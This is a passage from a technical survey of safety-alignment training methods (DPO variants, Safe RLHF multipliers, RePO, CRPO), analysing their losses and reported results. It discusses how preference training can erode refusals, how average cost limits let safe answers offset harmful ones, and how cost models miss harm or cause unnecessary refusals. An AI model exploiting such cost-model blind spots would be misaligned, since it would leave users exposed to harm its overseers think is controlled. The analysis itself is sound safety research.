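Their explanation is geometric. A model turns its internal state into scores for each word by comparing that state with a vector for the word. Training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected words, and any word that points in this direction gains. As a toy example, suppose "Yes", "No" and "Never" lie at 1, −1 and −2 on a single scale. Moving from "Never" towards "No" is a move of +1, which is also towards "Yes". If the state shifts by 1, the logits of the three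 words change by +1, −1 and −2. Starting from probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, "Yes" rises to 47%, "No" falls to 51% and "Never" falls to 2%. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown from 2.1 to 3.1, as the loss intended. (Yuan and colleagues prove that a preferred single word should gain, but they assume that training leaves the internal state unchanged.)

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither refused, a reward model chose between them. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

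They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drop was similar on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so an ordinary trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop. Training only on pairs of two refusals also caused it, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

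To find the responsible pairs, Razin and colleagues score how similar the two responses look to the model:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_{k} h^-_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the model's internal states at each token of the preferred and rejected responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Training on the full dataset with an added supervised term also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back.

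A closed hinge leaves a known harmful response uncorrected, which a higher required margin can fix. Displacement is a separate failure that happens while the loss is active. It makes harmful responses outside the pair more likely, and no preference loss has a term for those responses. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −2 and −4, responses outside the pair make up 85% of all samples.

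A hinge might even limit displacement. The toy model started with a margin of 2.1, so a hinge with a required margin of 1 would have made no update, leaving "Yes" at 10%, whereas DPO keeps updating. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with DPO on four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses gained probability at first but later lost it, while responses that appeared in no pair gained. Stopping earlier would have avoided the later stage. However, a hinge gives no protection until a pair reaches the required margin. The theory of Razin and colleagues covers SLiC's hinge as well as DPO and IPO, but their refusal experiments used only the smooth losses, so it remains unknown how much a hinge would have reduced the damage.

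### Penalties that treat the two responses separately

Some methods also control training on each response separately. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting in safety training to the model understanding one response in a pair better than the other. They adjust how strongly the model trains on each response accordingly.

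DPO-Positive adds a gated penalty to DPO that is active only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. In the notation used here, Yuan and colleagues' version of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda \max(0,\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x))\big)$$

Suppose training has moved the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses from −2 and −4 to −3 and −7. The margin has grown by 2, so DPO with $\beta = 1$ gives both responses a weight of 0.12. Because the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 1, DPO-Positive's penalty with $\lambda = 2$ raises the weight on the preferred response to 1.5 and the weight on the rejected one to 0.5. The penalty turns on when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was at the start, unlike a hinge that turns off when a target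 is met. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the preferred responses became more likely with DPO-Positive. Applied to refusals, it should counteract the drop in probability of the specific refusals in the data, but it has no term for harmful responses outside the pair.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* adds such a term in a different method, also abbreviated DPOP. It penalises the response that the reference model would give, but only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly. This adds a correction that the pair lacks if the reference model would comply with a harmful request, but it could work against safety if the reference model would refuse.

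Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, place a separate hinge on each response. Their loss, APO-hinge-zero, is

$$\max(0,\ 1 - \beta r_w) + \max(0,\ 1 + \beta r_l), \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ for the preferred and rejected responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second hinge keeps lowering the rejected response until its log-probability has fallen by 10, whatever happens to the preferred one. A response that starts at −4 would have to reach −14, a probability below one in a million. This removes the weakness that a good preferred response can excuse a common harmful one. The gradients remain entangled, however, and a step that raises the preferred response can still raise the rejected one.

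They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction tuning | 32.9 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 34.4 | 15.0 |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| APO-zero, the smooth version | 34.0 | 15.7 |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0 | 17.1 |

Yao, Yuan and Chen credit the gains to sparse updates. They argue that a smooth loss wastes updates on pairs that a small model has already learned. They also suggest that the better answer in many easy pairs is just the longer one, so dropping these pairs early makes the model learn about quality rather than length.

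Their observations undermine this explanation. They report that at $\beta = 0.1$ the log-ratios rarely passed the threshold, so most pairs kept their gradient throughout training. (Their definitions appear to apply $\beta$ twice, which would raise the threshold from 10 to 100 and could explain why.) At $\beta = 1$ or more, the gates closed early and training stagnated. Another of their losses, which also cut off easy pairs, scored below the untrained baseline, and they attributed this to small models needing easy examples. The differences in the table are also small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.7 points. RePO is much better evidence for sparse updates, since a large share of its pairs had zero gradient.

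In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue similarly for shifting training effort from correctly ranked pairs to misranked ones. They count a pair as correctly ranked if the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one. This is a very low bar for safety, because a harmful rejected response could still appear in almost half of all samples.

### Pairs in which both responses are unsafe

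Ordinary preference data may favour a harmful response because it is more useful. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, add a label to each response that marks it as safe or unsafe. *Suan* (2026) describes what their method then does with each pair:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the order |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the order |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the two |
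| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discard the pair |

According to *BSO* (2026), the loss also adds a safety margin $\Delta$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which keeps their weight high for longer. With $\beta = 1$ and a margin 2 above the reference model's, $\Delta = 2$ would raise the weight from 0.12 to 0.50.

Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe removes the largest share of data from the prompts where the model is worst. If 90% of the responses to a prompt are unsafe and the two responses in each pair are independent, the rule discards 81% of the pairs for that prompt. If every response is unsafe, it discards all of them, and the prompt contributes no corrective signal. GRPO would sample the prompt again later, but with a fixed dataset the signal stays missing throughout training unless corrections on other prompts carry over.

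The rule makes sense because training on two unsafe responses would teach the model to prefer one of them, and the order may reflect only which is more useful to someone with a harmful aim. Razin and colleagues also found that training on pairs of two non-refusals reduced refusals. Pairs of two refusals had the same effect, which suggests that some of the pairs SafeDPO keeps may also be a problem. Methods with a separate harm score, such as Safe RLHF, can distinguish a mildly harmful response from a severely harmful one, but they require training an additional model.

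A simpler remedy is to add a safe response to each prompt that has none, which turns a discarded pair into one with a clear contrast. Experiments by Razin and colleagues give this some support. When they trained on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a varied set of models and were labeled by human raters, the preferred responses became more likely and the models kept their tendency to refuse.

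## Safe RLHF and its safety budget

Safe RLHF uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score under a limit. The weight on harm, called the multiplier, rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. A low average therefore reduces the weight on harm for every prompt, including those the model still answers harmfully.

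### Two scores and a limit on the average

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The workers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learns from the harm rankings and the labels, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

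Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful response above that of the other, and the remaining terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. This makes $\sigma(C)$ an estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at a cost of $-3$.

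Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues judged this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

They set $d$ to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two, where the average cost therefore had to stay below $-3$. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the multiplier:

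$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The effective score for each response is $(R - \lambda C)/(1 + \lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward $R$ and the cost $C$ have equal weight. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the cost has only 9% of the total weight.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and Dai and colleagues found that helpfulness also improved. They also collected new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

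The printed loss applies PPO's clip to the cost in the wrong direction. PPO takes a minimum because training raises its objective, but the paper uses the same minimum for the cost, which training lowers. Suppose a harmful token has a cost advantage of $+1$ and its ratio has risen to 1.5. With the paper's clip range of 0.1, the minimum of 1.5 and 1.1 is the constant 1.1, so the cost term has no gradient. At a ratio of 0.5, the gradient is still active. The printed formula therefore stops correcting harmful tokens when they have become more likely. Taking a maximum would fix this, as would combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping. The experiments did reduce harm, so the code may well differ from the formula.

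### Can the multiplier reach zero?

The update for the multiplier is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k\, e^{\alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. An exponential is always positive, so the multiplier can approach zero but never reach it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, uses the same rule.

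$\lambda_k$ approaches zero slowly because it also appears in the exponent. If the average cost stays a fixed distance $m$ below the limit, $1/\lambda_k$ grows by about $\alpha m$ per update.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, use an additive rule that does reach zero. Their method trains models to obey a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, even when the user asks for something that conflicts with it. A judge model scores obedience and usefulness to the user separately from 0 to 1, and the average obedience must be at least $\tau = 0.7$:

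$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_t - \eta_\lambda\big(\text{average obedience} - \tau\big)\Big)$$

The table compares the two kinds of rule. Both start at 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, and the average stays 3 units on the safe side of the limit. (HIPO's own scores could never be that far from the limit.)

| Updates | Multiplier, Safe RLHF's rule | Share of weight on cost | Multiplier, additive rule |
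|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 38% | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 28% | 0 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 9% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 0 |

When HIPO's multiplier is zero, its combined advantage is just the advantage for usefulness, so obedience has no influence until its average falls below 0.7. Safe RLHF always keeps some penalty, but a small multiplier recovers slowly. If the average cost jumped to 3 above the limit after 1,000 updates, Safe RLHF's rule would take about another 1,000 updates to return the multiplier to 1, while the additive rule would take 34.

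A multiplier above zero can still be too small to discourage a harmful answer. Suppose a harmful answer scores 2 points more than a refusal on reward and 5 points more on cost. The combined score $R - \lambda C$ is higher for the refusal only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. In the table, Safe RLHF's multiplier falls below that value after about 50 updates. Training then makes the harmful answer more likely until the average cost exceeds the limit and the multiplier rises back above 0.4.

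Such a limit therefore tends to become a target. Chen and colleagues used HIPO to train five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using equal numbers of prompts with and without a conflict between user and system. On the conflicting test prompts, all five ended with obedience scores between 0.68 and 0.70. Training on obedience alone gave the four models tested scores between 0.75 and 0.85, but made them much less useful to the user. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.70 for obedience and 0.56 for usefulness with HIPO, compared with 0.85 and 0.21 when trained on obedience alone. Stopping at the limit is what the developers asked for, and it kept the models much more useful, but it means that developers have to set the limit at the level of safety they actually want.

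HIPO also improved safety somewhat, although it did not train on harm directly. When Qwen3-1.7B had a safety-oriented system prompt, attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset succeeded 22.6% of the time after HIPO training, down from 30.6% before.

### Lag and oscillation

The multiplier responds only after violations have happened. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the penalty is too weak at first, then overshoots, and the policy alternates between breaking the constraint and being too cautious. Safe RLHF estimates the average cost with a moving average, which smooths out noise but further delays the multiplier's response.

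In a toy version, each update raises the multiplier by a quarter of the excess cost, which is the average cost minus the limit. The cost then falls by the multiplier minus 1. The last column shows the result when the penalty also includes half of the current excess cost.

| Update | Multiplier | Excess cost | Excess cost with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
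| 6 | 1.1 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

In the basic version, the multiplier keeps falling for as long as the cost is under the limit, so it is at its lowest when the cost crosses the limit again, just when the model most needs the penalty. The cycle then repeats. With the extra term, the penalty reacts immediately and the swings die out.

This extra term is the proportional part of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The ordinary multiplier is the integral part, since it sums past violations. The derivative part reacts to how quickly the cost is changing. According to Zhang and colleagues, PID controllers add settings to tune, lack theoretical guarantees and often fail to beat the ordinary rule in practice. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}$ times the squared violation, which makes the effective multiplier $\lambda$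 plus $\rho$ times the current violation, so it also responds at once.

Their own method combines this penalty with a network that predicts a separate multiplier for each situation. They report safer behaviour, higher returns and steadier training on control tasks. A language model could similarly be trained with a multiplier for each prompt, which could keep the penalty high on dangerous requests after responses had become safe on average. But because such a network generalises, its errors on one prompt can spread to similar ones.

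### Multipliers compared with fixed weights

The alternative is to maximise $R - \nu C$ with a constant weight $\nu$. Dai and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but improved helpfulness and harmlessness less than the multiplier did. This is fairly direct evidence for adjusting the weight during training, though it comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

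Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that the benefit of a Lagrangian multiplier depends on the model. They trained models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems, with no safety goal, and compared nine ways of combining the goals, including fixed weights and a multiplier. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixed weights and the multiplier both improved conciseness and clarity but sacrificed accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B, the multiplier improved all three, while fixed weights again sacrificed one goal for the others. A multiplier can therefore help, but it doesn't reliably prevent training from sacrificing the harder goal.

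Their theory explains why. To first order, a goal improves if its score has a positive covariance with the combined score, calculated over responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. Applied to $R - \lambda C$, the change in average cost is proportional to

$$\text{Cov}(C, R) - \lambda\, \text{Var}(C)$$

The cost falls only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\text{Cov}(C,R)/\text{Var}(C)$, which is again 0.4 for the earlier pair of responses. If harmful answers tend to look more helpful, this threshold is positive, and training with a smaller $\lambda$ makes the model more harmful on average, even if $\lambda$ never reaches zero.

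Lu and Jiang propose a controller, COVER, that raises a goal's weight when the goal's covariance with the training signal drops below a target. On the mathematics test, accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak with COVER, compared with 14.9 points with fixed weights. A similar rule for safety could react when harm was starting to grow but still within the limit, which an ordinary multiplier can't do.

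### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Even a perfectly adjusted multiplier enforces only the average. Suppose the answers to two prompts have costs of $-3$ and $+2$. Their average is $-0.5$, so a limit of zero is met and the multiplier falls, although one answer is harmful. A rectified average counts only the positive costs:

$$\frac{\max(-3, 0) + \max(2, 0)}{2} = \frac{0 + 2}{2} = 1$$

This stays above zero as long as any answer has a positive cost. The ordinary average can also improve without any change to the harmful answer. If the first answer became even more cautious and its cost fell to $-5$, the average would fall to $-1.5$. A stricter limit helps but doesn't remove the problem, since costs of $-10$ and $+2$ average $-4$, which satisfies even the limit of $-3$ used in Safe RLHF's later rounds.

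HIPO's results contain a mild example. Phi-3 scored 0.68 for obedience on conflicting prompts and 0.74 on the others. The average of 0.71 met the limit, but the score on conflicting prompts, where the constraint mattered most, did not.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with a constraint on the average made it no safer, while training with their rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. This is the clearest evidence that the averaging problem arises in practice.

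Their method is also abbreviated RePO, but has nothing to do with the preference loss of that name. They prove that requiring $C \le 0$ for every response is equivalent to solving

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ -\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

If any possible response has a positive cost, the inner maximum can increase the penalty without limit. If none has, the penalty is zero for every $\lambda$. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on real language models, which give every response at least a tiny probability and so cannot meet the requirement exactly. In practice, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ by a multiple of the rectified average after each batch, never lowers it, and caps it at a preset maximum.

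Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to safety and helpfulness in sequence. The first two result columns use the cost model from training, and the last uses GPT-4 as the judge on a different set of prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
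| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows compensation clearly. Its average cost was almost 7 points below zero, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe. RePO did much better on both models without reducing the average reward. The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't quite isolate the effect of the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. RePO also achieved a lower average cost, so some of its advantage may come from a penalty that never weakens. Testing a version of Safe RLHF whose multiplier could only rise would separate the two explanations.

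The algorithm also departs from the formula by training only on helpfulness when a response's cost is zero or less, and on the reward and cost advantages together otherwise. This discards part of the correction, because the formula would also make a safe response more likely when its cost is lower than expected.

Suppose a model refuses a request 5% of the time. Refusing has a cost of $-3$, complying has a cost of $+2$, and the reward for complying is 2 points higher. With a multiplier of 1 and accurate baselines, Safe RLHF's weighting gives the logit for refusing an expected gradient of $+0.07$. RePO's gives $-0.09$, because the few refusals count only as unhelpful. Even with an unlimited penalty, RePO's gradient would stay negative until refusals reached about 29%. The models in the experiments were already safe over 40% of the time, so this may not have affected them much, but it is a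 concern for prompts that a model almost always answers harmfully. Computing one advantage from $R - \lambda \max(C, 0)$ would avoid the problem once $\lambda$ was above 1.

### A hinge on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, take the opposite view on where the hinge belongs. Their method, CS-RLHF, applies it to the expected cost and keeps the penalty weight fixed:

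$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta), 0\big)$$

Safe RLHF argues that enforcing safety on every sample would mean controlling the worst case over all possible responses, which it calls "brittle". This is a good objection to an exact constraint on every response, since a single error by the cost model could dominate training. It is much weaker against a rectified average, where one response among a thousand has only a thousandth of the weight.

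A fixed weight with a hinge on the average cost removes the lag, but it makes it easier for safe answers to offset harmful ones. If two answers have costs of $-3$ and $+2$, the average is $-0.5$, so the penalty is exactly zero and the harmful answer gets no corrective signal from it. Safe RLHF would at least keep a shrinking penalty. If the average rose to $+0.1$, the hinge would apply the full penalty to every response again.

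Their theorem guarantees that the best policy under this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. The required weight doubles if rewards can be negative. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight chosen by experiment and don't estimate $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't establish this bound for the models they trained.

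Their cost scores do limit compensation in another way, because the classifier they train gives each response a cost between 0 and 1. A very safe answer therefore can't offset harmful ones with a large negative cost. If the average cost can be at most 0.1, no more than a fifth of responses can score 0.5 or higher. Safe RLHF's scores are unbounded, so one response at $-10$ can offset five at $+2$.

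In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to CS-RLHF's own cost model. These results don't show that a hinge on the average is better than a multiplier, because CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, and the new cost model could account for most of the gain.

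### Limiting how many examples get worse

A developer may care more about how often a model fails than about its average score. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of failures directly, in a setting where someone fine-tunes an already aligned model on a new task. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure the degradation $\Delta_i$, which is how far the log-probability of the safe response has fallen since alignment. A chance constraint requires that

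$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

They set $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of safe responses may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. They prove that limiting the average degradation can't guarantee this, even when degradation is never negative. For example, with an average limit of 0.05, almost half of the examples could exceed 0.1.

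The count of failures is a step function with no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a ramp, $\max(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau), 0)$. The ramp is never smaller than the step, so keeping its average below $\alpha$ also satisfies the original constraint. With $\beta = 10$, the ramp simplifies to $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$. Training therefore constrains a rectified average, much like RePO's, to stay below 0.005. This is far stricter than a 5% limit on failures. In a set of 100 examples, a single one with a degradation of 0.5 is enough to reach the limit.

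The method computes a correction at every step instead of using a multiplier that accumulates over time. If the ordinary fine-tuning gradient would keep the constraint satisfied, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the gradient that keeps the constraint satisfied. This removes the multiplier's lag, although estimates from small batches can still allow violations.

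The experiments fine-tuned three models on data in which half as many harmful examples as the training budget had joined the ordinary task examples. These are the percentages of harmful responses to 700 test prompts, with school mathematics as the new task:

| Model | Before alignment | After alignment | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
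| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 |

The method kept harm close to the aligned model's level in all three cases, but the smallest model solved 26.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the seven other defences in the main comparison were about as safe, but models trained with them learned less mathematics. The comparison didn't include a version of the method that limits average degradation, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of limiting failures.

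The Llama row shows a more basic limitation of Entesari and Fazlyab's method, which protects earlier safety training but can't make up for its failures. The safety classifier scored the aligned model as considerably more harmful than the original, and the constraint preserved that harmfulness. The method measures degradation from the aligned model, so harm already present in that model counts as none.

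*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods that replace the average cost: HC-RLHF, which seeks a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Harm that the cost score misses

All methods that use a cost model depend on its accuracy. Safe RLHF's cost models classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmful response a cost of $-2$, that negative cost can offset harm elsewhere in Safe RLHF, and RePO trains on the response's helpfulness alone. Such errors probably matter more as training goes on, because the policy learns to avoid the harmful responses that the cost model flags, while those it misses can continue to earn reward.

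The opposite error, marking a safe response as harmful, leads to unnecessary refusals. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless answers. In a sample of 1,000 responses, it marked only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. This is so far below the accuracy reported for Safe RLHF that the choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap.

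They also blame the loss, arguing that five responses produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the ranking can push a safe response's cost above zero. The loss printed in *Safe RLHF* doesn't have this problem, because every comparison includes the safety labels of both responses. Each response appears in four comparisons, so it has four label terms. If the most harmful of five safe responses had a cost of zero, its label terms would push that cost down with a total strength of 2, and the comparisons would push it up with at most 2. Sensitivity to keywords is a more convincing explanation for the errors.

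A response with a cost of $-0.1$ falls below the threshold of 0 and so counts as safe, but the cost model estimates a 48% chance that it is harmful. Safe RLHF continues to lower the cost of such a response to the extent that the multiplier allows, while RePO applies no cost penalty. Moving RePO's gate from 0 to $-3$ would keep the penalty active until the estimated chance of harm was below 5%, but it would also cause more refusals.

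Small changes can also add up under the literal chance constraint. If every safe response lost just under a tenth of its probability, none would count as a failure. If developers then used each resulting model as the reference for the next round of fine-tuning, ten such rounds could reduce each response to about 37% of its original probability without any recorded violation. The ramp limits this accumulation much more strictly, and keeping the original aligned model as the reference would prevent it.

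## Alternating between reward steps and safety steps

A multiplier method combines reward and cost in every update and gradually adjusts their weights, whereas constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) follows the gradient of only one of them in each update. It uses the cost when the current average cost exceeds a threshold, and the reward otherwise. CRPO can therefore respond to a violation in the very next update, but only if its cost estimate shows one. During reward updates, the cost has no influence on how the policy changes.

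### The CRPO algorithm

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, allow for several costs, each with its own limit $b_i$, and a shared tolerance $\epsilon$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Estimate the future reward and costs of each action under the current policy.
2. Average these estimates over a batch to get an expected cost $\hat J_i$ for each limit.
3. If every $\hat J_i$ is at most $b_i + \epsilon$, store the current policy as acceptable and take one step that raises the reward.
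4. Otherwise, choose any one of the violated limits and take one step that lowers that cost, ignoring the reward.

The algorithm finally returns a policy drawn at random from the stored ones. Each step can use PPO or any similar method. For a language model, the cost estimate could be the average score that a cost model gives to a batch of responses. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm would prevent very safe answers about one kind from offsetting bad answers about another. However, the average within each limit would still hide individual failures.

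Switching between an objective and a constraint is a much older idea than reinforcement learning from human feedback. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) traces it to a 1967 paper by Boris Polyak, while *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) credits Naum Shor. The classical switching subgradient method minimises a function under a constraint. Each step uses the function's subgradient if the constraint holds within a tolerance, and the constraint's subgradient if it doesn't.

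### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main theorem in *CRPO* covers a problem with finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$, where the policy has a separate parameter for each combination. It assumes natural policy gradient steps, which rescale the gradient to account for how each parameter affects the policy, and accurate estimates of future reward and cost. The tolerance and the step size must both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of updates. With high probability, the returned policy then satisfies

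$$J_R(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J_R(\pi_{\text{out}})] \le O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limits and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The same bound holds for the amount by which each expected cost exceeds its limit. Halving the error takes four times as many updates, and each update also needs more work to estimate the values accurately. The starting policy doesn't have to meet the limits.

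A similar theorem covers policies that are two-layer neural networks, but it adds an error that more training doesn't remove. This error shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network about 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues point out that their bound on violations shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the best earlier bound for a multiplier method shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$, so halving the earlier bound takes 16 times as many updates. However, the multiplier method may do better in practice than its proof guarantees.

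Neither theorem applies to a large language model trained with PPO or GRPO. Guarantees for general nonconvex problems are weaker. In *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization*, Jia and Grimmer (2022) use switching steps to solve a series of easier, convex problems, and can keep the result of every round within the limits. But they prove only that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, and that point may be far from the best solution.

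The theory also differs from practice because its guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from the acceptable ones, whereas developers usually keep a late checkpoint. They could follow the theorem more closely by saving checkpoints only when the cost estimate is within the limit.

### Experiments against a tuned multiplier

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole while avoiding certain zones and large angles. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum swings up to a target height while avoiding force in certain directions. They compared CRPO with a multiplier method that used the same underlying optimiser, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They chose the multiplier's best learning rate for each task, 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot.

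CRPO met the limits much sooner than the multiplier method, kept costs almost exactly at the limits and earned more reward. The multiplier method eventually met the limits too, but first alternated between enforcing them too strongly and too weakly. The comparison somewhat favours CRPO because the multiplier started at zero, so the costs had no effect at first. Still, the tenfold difference between the best learning rates suggests that multipliers are harder to tune.

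CRPO's learning curves on Acrobot were almost identical for tolerances from 0.5 to 10. Even a tolerance of 10 is small there, because an episode has 500 steps and each can add 1 to a cost. For a language model whose cost is the share of harmful answers, a tolerance of one percentage point could matter a lot.

A later test was less favourable to switching. In *humancompatible.train*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict incomes while limiting how far its predictions could differ between groups of people. Switching and an augmented Lagrangian both kept the predictions within the limits, but the augmented Lagrangian reduced the prediction loss faster. Both studies are small, so it is unclear which approach is better in general.

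### Behaviour near the limit

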